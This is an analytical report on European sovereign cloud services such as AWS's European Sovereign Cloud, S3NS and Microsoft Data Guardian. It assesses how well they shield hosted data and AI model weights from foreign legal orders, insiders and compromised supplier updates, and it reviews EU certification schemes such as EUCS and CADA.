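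The reviewers interviewed several of Nitro's senior engineers, including its lead engineer, and read AWS's internal design documents. They considered what operators, developers and other employees could do, and looked for any other way into the servers. They found no gap in the design that would undermine the seven claims. They also found that quotas limit how many systems an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

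Redford and Kuan did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS implemented the design. They left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the software on them, as well as physical security and a general assessment of the services that control AWS's virtual machines. These parts handle the weights or could be altered to reveal them. They could not confirm that AWS's information was accurate or that the real system matched the design. They also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was compelled to.

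The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a backdoor for its staff, since one would probably have shown up in the documents and interviews. The reviewers didn't look for programming errors, so the review is weak evidence about those. It also predates the European Sovereign Cloud by almost three years. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a new review that covers the hypervisor, the cards and the accelerators, with access to the source code.

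### The auditors and the BSI

AWS wrote its own requirements for the cloud and called them the Sovereign Reference Framework. The framework covers governance, operations, the location of data and isolation from other regions, and links each requirement to the controls that are meant to meet it. AWS says it treats every requirement as binding, and it said an outside auditor would validate them in 2026. Amazon's launch announcement in January 2026 already called the framework "independently validated", which seems premature.

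The first audit reports came after the launch. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* describes two of them, covering 69 services. One is a SOC 2 report, a common format for audits of security controls. The auditors also mapped the controls in it to AWS's framework. The other report uses C5, the cloud security catalogue of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. AWS also obtained seven ISO certificates.

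Both reports are Type 1, meaning the auditors assessed whether the controls were suitable on one date. A Type 2 report would show whether the controls worked over a period of months. Amazon launched the cloud with more than 90 services, so if both sources count services the same way, the first reports left out more than twenty. AWS chooses and pays the auditors for its regular security audits, and customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. Under the data-processing terms, customers have no direct right to send in their own inspectors, but they can ask AWS for a different audit and end the contract if AWS declines.

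The BSI has a cooperation agreement with AWS on operational separation and data flows. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said at the launch that the agency was pleased to contribute to the cloud's design and would monitor how AWS implemented the security and sovereignty features. She wants hyperscalers to serve Europe from separately operated clouds like this one. But the BSI has not certified that Amazon can't obtain the data. Private auditors issued the C5 report, based on the catalogue the BSI wrote.

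### Amazon's power as owner

Amazon calls the cloud "independently operated". That seems fair for daily work, since the people who replace disks, answer support calls and deploy software are in the EU and work for companies there, but the claim is weaker at board level.

Under German law, the shareholders of a GmbH can instruct its managing directors and can usually dismiss them at any time. The directors must act in the company's interest and don't have to follow an instruction to break the law, but if they refuse, the shareholders can look for replacements who read the law differently. Amazon named Kathrin Renz as the first managing director in June 2025, but by the launch seven months later it presented Israël and Hoechbauer instead. The change was Amazon's decision, though it may have been routine.

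The company's articles of association give the directors and the advisory board additional rights. Shareholders can amend the articles with three quarters of the votes, and Amazon has announced no other shareholder, so it could probably amend them alone. An amendment takes effect only when it appears in the public commercial register, so Amazon couldn't make one secretly.

AWS promises customers 12 months' notice of a material change to the articles, with two exceptions. It can skip the notice if applicable law requires the change, and the addendum does not limit this to European law. It can also skip the notice if the advisory board agrees unanimously that the change won't harm the cloud's independence or AWS's obligations to customers. Either independent member can therefore insist on a year's notice, but neither can stop the change. A year should be enough for most customers to move their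 data elsewhere, so this is one of the more useful promises in the contract.

### US orders

AWS does not claim that the cloud is immune from American law. The addendum sets out what happens when any government makes a binding demand for a customer's content:

1. AWS tries to redirect the government to the customer.
2. If AWS is still compelled to disclose, it notifies the customer promptly, provided the law allows this. Otherwise it seeks a waiver of the ban on telling the customer.
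3. It uses all legally valid efforts to challenge a demand that conflicts with EU or national law, or is too broad.
4. If it loses, it hands over the minimum needed to comply.

AWS has thus promised to resist an order, but not to refuse it in the end. Its duties to redirect the demand and notify the customer cover only content, which under AWS's terms excludes labels, permissions and similar metadata.

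AWS's best argument is that it can respond to a legal demand only where it has the technical ability to do so, and that the CLOUD Act doesn't limit the measures it offers customers to prevent access. If Nitro works as described, no Amazon employee can currently copy a virtual machine's memory, even if a US court orders it. Amazon would have to build the capability first, and it is doubtful that the Act allows a court to require that.

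Where staff in the EU can reach the data, AWS has to rely on them to refuse demands for it. AWS trains them to handle such demands in line with EU law, and their employment terms require them to follow that law. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that online commenters debated how this would work in practice. One suggested that Amazon could tell the US government that its European employees had refused to break EU law. Others replied that Amazon could disguise what a command did, or send American employees to Europe temporarily. The contract's staffing rule would prohibit most such visits, because the visitors would need an EU employer and EU residence or citizenship. The rule wouldn't stop a disguised command, because the European operator would carry it out without knowing its purpose.

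A more basic problem is that Amazon ultimately controls the companies in Brandenburg, so the Cologne scholars' conclusion about American parents applies to them too. AWS replies that the CLOUD Act also covers European providers with a presence in the United States, and that providers can challenge orders that conflict with foreign law. AWS is right about European providers, as OVHcloud's experience in Canada suggests. But the right to challenge orders is weaker while the EU has no data-access agreement with the United States.

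A developer's position also differs from a hospital's because the GDPR's restriction on foreign orders applies to personal data, which model weights generally are not. The EU's Data Act has a comparable rule for other data in the cloud, but it allows some foreign orders without an international agreement if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions.

In October 2023, Latombe objected in a written question, *Lancement de l' « AWS European Sovereign Cloud »*, that the planned cloud would remain subject to the CLOUD Act and US surveillance law, and that the BSI's president had welcomed it anyway. The French government replied in April 2024 that the BSI's view bound neither France nor the EU, and that C5 had not been recognised as equivalent to SecNumCloud. It said AWS would have to meet SecNumCloud 3.2 like any other provider, including its rules on non-European law.

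The government did not say whether AWS could meet the requirements, but SecNumCloud's ownership caps rule out a cloud that Amazon owns outright, however well AWS separates it. The BSI wants separate technology and organisation, and ANSSI also wants a different owner.

### Microsoft's supervised access

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a lighter arrangement, called Data Guardian, for its existing European regions. Under it, Microsoft employees living in Europe control remote access to those regions' systems. If an engineer elsewhere needs access, these employees approve the session and watch it live, and Microsoft records it in a log designed to reveal tampering. AWS's addendum is stricter because it gives staff outside the EU no access to customers' content. Microsoft's arrangement resembles its old German cloud, except that the supervisors now work for Microsoft rather than T-Systems, so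 no outside company can refuse a request. It avoids the problems that made the German cloud unpopular, since customers keep their existing accounts and Microsoft's full range of services.

### Protection against a break-in elsewhere

Separation is more useful against intruders than against court orders. If hackers took over the account of a US-based AWS engineer who administers the ordinary regions, they could try to create logins, change permissions or copy disks in those regions. But the account has no rights in the sovereign cloud in Brandenburg, which uses a separate identity system. If the hackers instead stole a key for signing login tokens, as Microsoft's attackers did in 2023, the sovereign cloud should reject tokens signed with it, provided that the two identity systems share no keys.

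The separation also leaves fewer insiders for a foreign intelligence service to target. AWS's staff outside the EU can't reach customers' content, so the service would have to recruit or deceive someone on the European team. In *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the cloud a "tremendous advancement" but warns businesses to know its limits. His praise seems justified for this threat. Few of the benefits depend on who owns the German companies, because an intruder, unlike an owner, can't give their directors instructions.

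This protection covers only weights that an AI developer keeps nowhere else. If another copy is in an ordinary AWS region, the hackers can take that one. Both clouds also use the same Nitro design and programming interfaces, so hackers who find a flaw in one may be able to use it in the other. Malicious code that got into AWS's shared software before release could reach Brandenburg in an ordinary update, without anyone crossing the boundary between the two login systems.

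## Software updates and hardware from the supplier

A supplier with no staff, shares or keys in a cloud can still reach the data there through the software it writes. Google's employees can't log in to S3NS, but S3NS's hypervisors, storage and control plane run Google's code. On a server without confidential computing, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. An update from Google could make S3NS's own machines copy that memory elsewhere.

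Google has strong commercial reasons not to do this, and it is unclear whether a government could force it to. In 2016 a US magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped its request after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government can demand such code.

Hackers have already used a supplier's updates to reach its customers. In 2019 they broke into the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, and in February 2020 they began adding a back door to its network-management program. SolarWinds signed the program and released it as a routine update, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026 that the attacks his agency handles increasingly come through suppliers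 and software components. He said buyers can't trace a program's origins the way they can trace a sausage back to the pig.

### From the build system to a production machine

An update to a cloud that runs on licensed software typically goes through six stages:

1. The supplier's programmers change the source code, the text that people write and read. An operator with access to the source can inspect the change but can't stop it.
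2. The supplier's build system compiles the source into binaries, the files that machines run. The operator usually has no part in this. The SolarWinds hackers struck here, so the company's stored source code looked clean.
3. The supplier signs the binaries. The signature proves who released a file, but a harmful file can have a valid signature.
4. The update reaches the operator. **This is the first point at which the operator can delay or refuse it**, and it can now inspect the files it would actually run.
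5. The operator installs the update on its production machines, all at once or a few at a time. It can still stop and restore the previous version.
6. The new code runs with the same access as the code it replaced. From now on the operator can only watch for unusual behaviour and react.

An operator that installs updates automatically gives up most of its control at stages 4 and 5. Strubel noted the irony that S3NS examines Google's updates far more closely than French ministries examine Microsoft's, which install almost automatically on the ministries' computers.

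### How S3NS screens Google's updates

S3NS runs two separate clouds, one for customers and a "quarantine" environment that contains no customer data. In Thales's account, S3NS's security director, Victor Vuillard, says the company diverts each Google release to quarantine. Automated tools open every binary, check it against a set of security criteria and compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the customers' cloud only after these checks.

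Strubel confirmed under oath that S3NS's teams can inspect, test and verify each update, and that they have the source code. His testimony is better evidence than the company's own description, although he explained the procedure without giving any results from it. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, also asked whether the aim was to be able to rebuild the software from the source code, but Strubel did not answer that part of her question.

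If S3NS reads Google's source code but installs binaries that Google compiled, it needs a way to show that the two match. Comparing each binary with its predecessor reveals what changed, but not whether the change came from the source code that S3NS read.

S3NS also receives too many updates for its nearly 200 employees to read the code closely, so automated tools must do nearly all the checking. Thales says that five million system components are updated in an average year, or about 13,700 a day. It doesn't define a component, and the total may count the same program many times if it runs on thousands of machines. But even if only one in a hundred updates were distinct, S3NS would have 137 to examine every day.

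### What the checks could catch

| Check | Would probably catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Openly malicious code; a new connection to an outside address | A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake; code added during the build |
| Comparing new binaries with old ones | A small fix that changes far more than it should | A harmful change in a large release; harmful code already in the old version |
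| Running the update in quarantine | Crashes; immediate attempts to contact outside systems | Code that waits for a date, a command or a particular customer |
| Watching the network in production | Large or unusual transfers | Small amounts of data hidden in normal traffic |

Keeping customer data out of quarantine protects customers, but it also gives hostile code a way to detect that it is being tested. The SolarWinds back door stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the hackers. In 2022 Latombe had heard that S3NS would have three days to check each release, and a test that short would have missed the SolarWinds back door.

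A deliberate flaw is even harder to find. A programmer who wants to let someone into a hypervisor can leave out one check on the size of an incoming message, which would look like an ordinary bug if a reviewer noticed it. Anyone who knows about the flaw can rent a virtual machine from S3NS like any other customer and attack the hypervisor from there. Strubel acknowledged the limits of code review, saying that cybersecurity would be a solved problem if reading code revealed every vulnerability.

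Comparing behaviour does sometimes expose a back door. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found one in xz, a widely used compression tool, because logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. The person who planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer. The engineer found it before most Linux systems had installed the altered version, but largely by luck.

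S3NS's screening therefore probably protects well against a crude or hurried attack through Google's update system, but it protects much less against a patient attacker who knows how S3NS tests.

### The pressure to install fixes quickly

The longer an operator spends checking an update, the longer its cloud runs software with known flaws. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that the number of vulnerabilities made public had grown by an average of 18% a year over five years, to 50,000 a year, and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. That share looks too high, because attackers are known to exploit only a small percentage of published vulnerabilities at all, so he may have meant a third of those they do exploit. Even on that reading, an operator that holds every fix for two weeks would be exposed to some serious attacks.

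An operator can reasonably install urgent fixes quickly and hold larger releases for longer, because a small fix is easier to compare with the previous version. But the supplier decides which updates to call urgent, so an intruder in its build system could label a harmful change urgent.

Strubel expects AI models to keep improving at finding vulnerabilities and writing code that exploits them. S3NS could use such models to examine Google's source code, but attackers can also use them to work out from a published fix which flaw it repairs, then attack the clouds that haven't installed it. That would leave S3NS less time for its own checks before installing a fix.

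### AWS's copy of the source code

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has no outside company between supplier and operator. In its answers to customers' questions, AWS doesn't mention a quarantine like S3NS's or a right for the German companies to refuse an update.

Amazon announced in June 2025 that authorised AWS employees who live in the EU would have independent access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain its European sovereign cloud's services. Amazon says the replica is meant "to support continuity even under extreme circumstances". It is therefore for emergencies, and Amazon doesn't present it as a way to check updates in normal times.

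To use the code in an emergency, the staff would have to compile it, test it and sign the result, since Nitro servers are designed to accept only signed software. They would also need engineers who know the code well enough to repair it. Amazon says its development centres in Ireland and Germany helped to create Nitro, so some of that knowledge exists in Europe. It doesn't say whether those engineers would be available to the sovereign cloud, or who would hold the signing keys.

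The replica could also help with secrecy if the European staff compiled the code themselves and compared the result with the binaries they receive. That would reveal tampering by an intruder who had compromised AWS's build system elsewhere. It would do less for a customer who distrusts Amazon, because Amazon employees would make the comparison.

### How long a cloud could run alone

Amazon makes the boldest claim, that its cloud can operate indefinitely after losing its connection to the rest of the world. Losing Amazon's support would be harder to survive. If the cables failed, Amazon could still fly in engineers and updates. If the US government banned Amazon from supporting the cloud, the staff would have the replica but no new code from their American colleagues.

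The inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), also warns that AWS's promise to give 12 months' notice before closing the cloud might be invalid if it obstructed a presidential decree.

The inquiry's report contains no figure from S3NS. Damien Lucas, who runs Scaleway, a French cloud provider, told the inquiry he had heard that some hybrid clouds expected to run for a year without fixes from their American partners. He didn't name them, and Scaleway competes with S3NS, so this is weak evidence of what S3NS believes. His reason for doubting the claim is stronger. Scaleway installs 72 updates a day, and a significant share of them fix security flaws. At that rate, a cloud cut off for a year would miss more than 26,000 updates.

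ANSSI gave no figure either, though Strubel warned that security would deteriorate quickly. The inquiry's report adds that SecNumCloud requires a provider to be able to operate its service independently, but doesn't protect the provider against losing access to updates.

Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology and cybersecurity director, said it would take "semestres" (half-years) before the risks became really serious. He argued that an attacker often needs ten to twenty small steps, and the defender only has to block one of them. But Google's representative told the same hearing that some critical flaws create an immediate risk. The rapporteur doubted that a cloud built on American technology could guarantee optimal security for six months.

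These estimates vary so much partly because people mean different things by "running". The machines might work for years, but the cloud could become unsafe as soon as someone found a serious flaw in an internet-facing part. Limantour's half-year estimate is plausible for the average flaw, but the first one attackers find may be worse than average.

S3NS would still have some ways to get fixes without Google. Many parts of a cloud are open-source programs, whose developers would continue to publish fixes, and S3NS has the source of Google's own code and could try to repair it. Google has promised customers of its ordinary cloud access to its code if it has to interrupt the service, but its representative admitted that continuing without Google "ne sera pas simple" (won't be simple). Most customers don't employ engineers who could maintain a hyperscaler's software, but S3NS has a better chance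 because it has been learning to operate Google's for several years.

### Running alone and keeping secrets

If S3NS disconnected its cloud from Google for a month and everything continued to work, that would show that no essential function depends on a response from Google. It would not rule out leaks, because software can send data out without needing a response. A hostile program could try to send out a few megabytes each night and carry on normally whenever the attempt failed. It would pass the test and start leaking again once the connection was restored.

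Conversely, a cloud could stop working within a day of losing contact with the supplier's licence server and still never reveal a customer's data.

Unlike a test, continuous isolation removes the route by which data could leave. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Google told the inquiry that it sells fully disconnected clouds, including AI, mainly to defence and financial customers. Microsoft also offers disconnected installations. Hostile code can still damage data or store up copies there, but an accomplice would have to carry the copies out. S3NS and the AWS European Sovereign Cloud serve customers over ordinary networks, so they can't isolate the whole service in this way.

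### Foreign processors and firmware

An operator can examine a binary before installing it, but can't realistically examine the billions of transistors in a processor. The American companies AMD and Intel design most server processors, and Nvidia, also American, designs most of the accelerators that run large AI models. Amazon and Google also design their own chips. The French company SiPearl has developed a processor for European supercomputers, but it uses designs from the British company Arm and is made in Taiwan.

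Julien Lépine, AWS's representative in France, told the Assemblée nationale that AWS relies on a worldwide supply chain for chips, routers, servers and disks. Workers in Ireland assemble and repair the servers for its European data centres, and AWS plans to do this work in Spain too. Local assembly makes spare parts easier to obtain and servers harder to tamper with during shipping, but the servers still contain chips from the same designers.

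Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, said that S3NS has its own hardware production lines. He gave no details, but he presumably meant lines that assemble servers, since S3NS doesn't make processors.

Chips also contain firmware, which the manufacturer writes and signs. Thales says access to Google's source code helps S3NS audit "all software and hardware layers". But Google can share only what it owns or has permission to share, and the code inside an AMD or Intel processor belongs to the chip's maker. S3NS can delay or refuse updates to such firmware, but it probably can't read the firmware's source code as it can Google's.

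A flaw in these protections can affect millions of machines. In 2025 Google researchers revealed that AMD had protected updates to its processors' internal instructions, called microcode, with an example key from a public standards document. Someone with administrator rights on a server could therefore write new microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's. The researchers demonstrated this by making the processor's random number generator always return 4. The flaw had existed in several generations of AMD processors before it was made public, and AMD has issued a fix.

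Chip makers also control the signing keys behind attestation. A developer's key service trusts an attestation report because a chain of signatures leads back to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Anyone who could use the manufacturer's top signing key could certify a fake chip, and the key service would then release the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. A European operator can't prevent this, because it doesn't control the top signing key. There is no public evidence that a government has ordered a chip maker to certify a fake chip, and such an order would raise the same unsettled question as the Apple case.

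Hardware also limits how long a disconnected cloud can last. When Chatelain asked about working computers that couldn't run Windows 11, Limantour told the inquiry that it required a newer security chip because ANSSI and other agencies considered an older hardware protection vulnerable. That explanation suited Microsoft, but owners can fix some hardware flaws only by replacing the hardware, and a cloud cut off from American technology would struggle to find replacements.

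### Remedies for a hostile update

Engineers have developed several ways to rely less on a supplier's assurances. The table compares these methods with what the companies and ANSSI have described publicly.

| Remedy | What it adds | S3NS | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible builds | Proof that a binary matches its source | No mention | No mention |
| Public log of released software | A trace of any version made for one customer | No mention | No mention |
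| Independent review | An outsider's judgement of the design or code | ANSSI's evaluation; S3NS also reads Google's source | NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro's design; private audits |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Less capacity for copying data out | Monitoring for abnormal behaviour; no published limit | A dedicated security centre; no published limit |

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. S3NS could compile Google's source itself and compare the result with what Google sent. Such a comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. It wouldn't reveal a flaw in the source, because both binaries would contain the flaw. The method is practical for large projects, since volunteers have made most packages reproducible in Debian, a version of Linux. Applying it to a whole hyperscale cloud would be much more work.

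A public log is a permanent list of the fingerprints of every released binary. If servers run only software on the list, the supplier can't secretly send a special version to one customer. Apple adopted this design in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in Apple's log, and Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The log doesn't stop Apple from releasing harmful code, but outsiders could find it.

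Independent reviewers struggle to keep up with daily updates. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023, and AWS has changed its software many times since. ANSSI's evaluation of S3NS is deeper and comes with yearly audits, but thousands of updates arrive between audits. Microsoft also gives ANSSI read-only access to some of its source code, according to Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France. Like S3NS, ANSSI would need a way to match that code to the binaries customers run.

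The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to list their software components. Strubel called this a first form of traceability. Such a list helps an operator quickly check whether it runs a component that hackers have altered, but doesn't show whether the other components are safe.

Limits on outbound traffic work even if every earlier check has failed, and they protect large secrets best. Hostile code could send out a two-terabyte weight file, or 16 trillion bits, in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it would need 185 days, which would give the operator far more time to notice. That rate still allows about 125,000 characters of plain text per second.

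The operator has to enforce the limit on equipment that the supplier's updates can't change, or a hostile update could remove it. The limit also does little to protect small secrets. The data key that decrypts the weight file is only 32 bytes long, so hostile code could hide it in a single network message. An attacker who already had a copy of the encrypted file could then decrypt the weights.

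## What certificates and assurance levels prove

Most customers can't inspect a hyperscaler's source code, interview its administrators or trace the owners of its subcontractors, so they rely on a certificate, in which an examiner states that a cloud service met certain criteria at a certain time. European governments have argued about the criteria since 2020, mainly about whether a company that must obey American orders should qualify for the highest assurance level.

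### The first draft of EUCS

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 allows certification schemes that apply in every member state. It sets three assurance levels, which differ in how thorough the examination must be. For "basic", the examiner only has to review technical documents. For "substantial", the examiner must also check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security functions work. For "high", the examiner must also run penetration tests, in which specialists attack the service as skilled intruders would.

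ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the first draft of the cloud scheme, EUCS, in December 2020. The draft would have required providers to disclose where they stored and processed data, but it didn't restrict who could own a provider, so an American hyperscaler with good security could have reached the "high" assurance level.

That was a problem for France because, under the Cybersecurity Act, national schemes lose their effect once an EU scheme covers the same type of service for the same purpose. EUCS could therefore have displaced SecNumCloud, the French qualification, along with its limits on foreign ownership.

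### Immunity requirements and "high+"

By 2022 the drafts of EUCS contained what officials called immunity requirements, meant to protect data from non-European law. A draft of May 2023 moved the strictest of them into a new top grade, known as "high+", for the most sensitive data. To get it, a provider had to meet conditions close to SecNumCloud's:

- It had its head office and global headquarters in the EU, and no company from outside the EU controlled it.
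- It operated the service from the EU and kept all customer data there.
- Employees with access to the data worked in the EU and had passed a screening.
- EU law governed its contracts.

A hyperscaler could have taken part only as the junior partner in a joint venture, as Google does in S3NS.

France led the supporters of the requirements, backed by Italy and Spain. They argued that good technical security doesn't protect data from a court that can order the provider to hand it over. In April 2024 eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and OVHcloud, publicly asked for the requirements to stay. Several of them sell cloud services and would have gained if American rivals had been excluded. Airbus is mainly a buyer, so its signature is better evidence that some customers wanted this protection.

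The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among the opponents. They saw the requirements as protectionist and objected to settling a political question in a technical document that ENISA was drafting with little public debate. In June 2024, 26 industry groups warned against discriminating between providers. Opponents also argued that hyperscalers spend far more on security than their smaller European competitors, so excluding them could make sensitive data easier to steal. Stronger security may help keep intruders out, but it doesn't resolve the concern about legal orders.

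ENISA's March 2024 draft dropped the immunity requirements and instead required providers to disclose where they store and process data and which countries' laws apply to them. In July 2024, France's data protection authority objected that providers could no longer use EUCS to show that they protect data from foreign governments.

The objection is correct. A hospital would learn from the disclosure that US law applies to AWS, which it probably knew already, but not whether AWS could retrieve a particular file if a US court ordered it to.

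### Where EUCS stands now

The EU has still not adopted EUCS. In June 2026, the Commission sent the European Parliament and the member states its bill for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), in which it announced that work on the scheme would resume. It also sided with the opponents on the main point, because it considers certification under the Cybersecurity Act unsuitable for sovereignty concerns that go beyond technical criteria.

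In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act to address risks in the supply of hardware and software. If all these plans succeed, EUCS will test a cloud's security, the revised Cybersecurity Act will address risky suppliers, and CADA will grade independence from foreign control. A customer will need to check more than one certificate, because a service could have the highest EUCS level and still be owned by a company that must obey American orders.

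### The Commission's scorecard for its own purchases

In October 2025 the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for buying its own cloud services, without waiting for EUCS. The tender is worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework grades each service from 0 to 4 on eight objectives. Grade 0 means that companies outside the EU have exclusive control, and grade 4 means complete EU control without critical foreign dependencies.

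The Commission uses the grades in two ways. A bidder must reach a minimum grade on each objective, or the Commission rejects the bid. Bidders that pass then receive a sovereignty score, which counts towards the award:

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × (*s*<sub>i</sub> / *m*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the service's mark on objective *i*, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the highest possible mark and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the objective's weight. The supply chain has a weight of 20%. Strategy, operations and technology have 15% each, legal exposure, data and AI, and security have 10% each, and environmental sustainability has 5%.

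The score works as a measure of industrial independence but is a poor guide to secrecy. A service with full marks on everything except legal exposure, where it gets none, would score 90%. A service with three quarters of the marks on every objective would score 75%. The first would look better, even though a foreign court might be able to order its owner to produce every file. The minimum grades are meant to prevent this, so a buyer who borrows the framework should rely more on them than on the total.

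In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts to four consortia made up mainly of European providers, according to *Cloud*, an article in the German publication Digital Magazin. The Commission wants other public bodies to follow its example. The awards show that some bidders met its minimum requirements. They are weaker evidence that those clouds keep data secret, because the Commission's definition of sovereignty includes energy use and European jobs as well as access to data.

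### CADA's four levels

CADA would replace the scorecard's average with four "Union assurance levels". A service must meet every criterion for its level and for the levels below it, so a good mark on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

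| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider in the EU; machines and data too, unless the customer requires otherwise | Provider, subcontractors and machines in the EU; data too, unless the customer requires otherwise | As level 2 | As level 2, but sensitive data may never leave |
| Staff | No rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens in the EU, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
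| Foreign control | Allowed | Allowed if the provider shows that foreign access and disruption are prevented | Barred, except from recognised countries | Barred |
| Support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from inside the EU | Only from inside the EU, by EU residents; no contractors under foreign control | As level 3 |
| Software | No list of components required | List of components; source-code audits of foreign security-relevant parts; a migration plan | As level 2 | List of components; no foreign company may control their development |
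| Security certificate | None; the provider must show that it meets current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

At levels 1 to 3, a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The rule seems aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within 48 hours.

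The clouds described earlier would probably reach different levels. Microsoft's Data Guardian lets engineers outside Europe connect under supervision. Level 2 requires all support to start and take place in the EU, so Data Guardian could probably reach only level 1 unless Microsoft changed it. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud meets the level 2 rules on location and support, so its level would depend on the test for foreign control.

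S3NS is a candidate for level 3. The European Commission expressly allows for joint ventures between a European company and a foreign one in its notes for auditors. But CADA defines "control" as decisive influence over a company, not as a fixed percentage of its shares, as SecNumCloud does. Auditors must also consider very long-term supply agreements with software makers when these come with structural links such as a shareholding. Google has both kinds of tie to S3NS, so an auditor would have to judge whether together they amount to control. S3NS would also have to ensure that its staff are EU citizens, which SecNumCloud's location rules don't require.

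Level 4 would exclude S3NS, because Google controls the development of its software. It might exclude nearly every other provider too, since even services with SecNumCloud qualification contain non-European technology. Some of that technology is open-source software, and although the criteria don't settle the point, an auditor could reasonably decide that no single company controls it.

### What "prevented" means at level 2

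A foreign-controlled provider can reach level 2 if it has "the necessary legal, technical and organisational measures" in place. These measures must prevent foreign states and companies from accessing customer data. The provider must also prevent disruption from abroad, and its foreign owner may not make it enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in European or national law.

"Prevented" could describe protections of very different strength. Amazon might say that it prevents access because its contract obliges it to contest foreign orders. A stronger argument is that its Nitro servers have no command for copying memory. The strictest reading would also require that Amazon be unable to add such a command in its next update. No cloud that gets its software from its owner could easily show that.

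The European Commission leans towards a strict reading in its list of evidence. It says a foreign-controlled provider should be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with any request for customer data, even encrypted data. Taken literally, that is impossible, because whoever runs a disk can copy its encrypted contents. Auditors will have to accept a weaker standard, which the Commission doesn't specify.

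The same list calls for proof that the customer will hear of any foreign request and confirmation that the provider refused it. AWS's current contract provides neither, because it lets AWS obey secrecy orders and hand over data if it challenges a request and loses. AWS's right to end a customer's service at a government's request also doesn't fit the rule on foreign sanctions. AWS could rewrite these clauses for public customers, but it couldn't exempt itself from a US court's order to keep a demand secret.

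The Commission itself seems doubtful that such clouds work. In Recital 48 of its bill, it concludes that the special versions providers have launched in response to European worries don't solve the core problems of foreign law and disruption. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a level that lets the same providers qualify. The most likely explanation is political, since three hyperscalers from outside the EU have more than 70% of the European market, and excluding them from all sensitive public work would leave many public bodies without a supplier.

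### The exception at level 3

Level 3 bars foreign control unless the Commission has recognised the provider's home country. As commentators have noted, the power to do this is in Article 18. The annex instead cites Article 19, which concerns self-assessment for level 1. That reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Under Article 18, a country has to meet six conditions:

1. The Commission has found that it protects personal data adequately.
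2. It can't use control over the provider in ways that conflict with the EU's rules on foreign access to non-personal data.
3. It can't force the provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that have no basis in European or national law.
4. It doesn't obstruct the supply of the provider's most advanced technology.
5. It keeps its market open to EU cloud services.
6. It gives EU-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

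The United States would struggle to qualify. Its adequacy decision covers only companies that certify their compliance, and the Commission would have to take that limit into account. The CLOUD Act makes the second condition hard to meet. American sanctions law seems incompatible with the third, because it binds American companies regardless of European law. On the fourth, Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission published its proposals.

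Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. The article still describes level 3 as possible for hyperscalers with sovereign structures in Europe. Under the proposed text, the Commission would first have to recognise the United States, and a company could not get around that requirement by changing its own structure.

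Recognizing a country would also change what a customer can infer from level 3. One service could qualify because nobody outside the EU controls it, and another because the Commission trusts the government of its owner's country. The Commission can withdraw recognition from a country that no longer meets the conditions, but this would not undo any disclosure of files in the meantime.

### Hardware and keys are outside the criteria

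The European Commission states at the start of its criteria that hardware is out of scope for all four levels. Servers still have to be in the EU, and auditors look at how the provider controls firmware changes. But no criterion concerns who designed the processor, writes its firmware or holds the signing keys that attestation depends on, so a cloud built entirely on AMD and Nvidia chips could reach level 4.

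This gap exists because Europe makes no competitive accelerators for large AI models, and a rule on chips would mean that no service could qualify for level 4. CADA instead encourages European hardware through public purchasing. Contracting authorities that buy innovative cloud services must consider the use of European technology, and the Commission suggests giving it at most 15 of 120 points.

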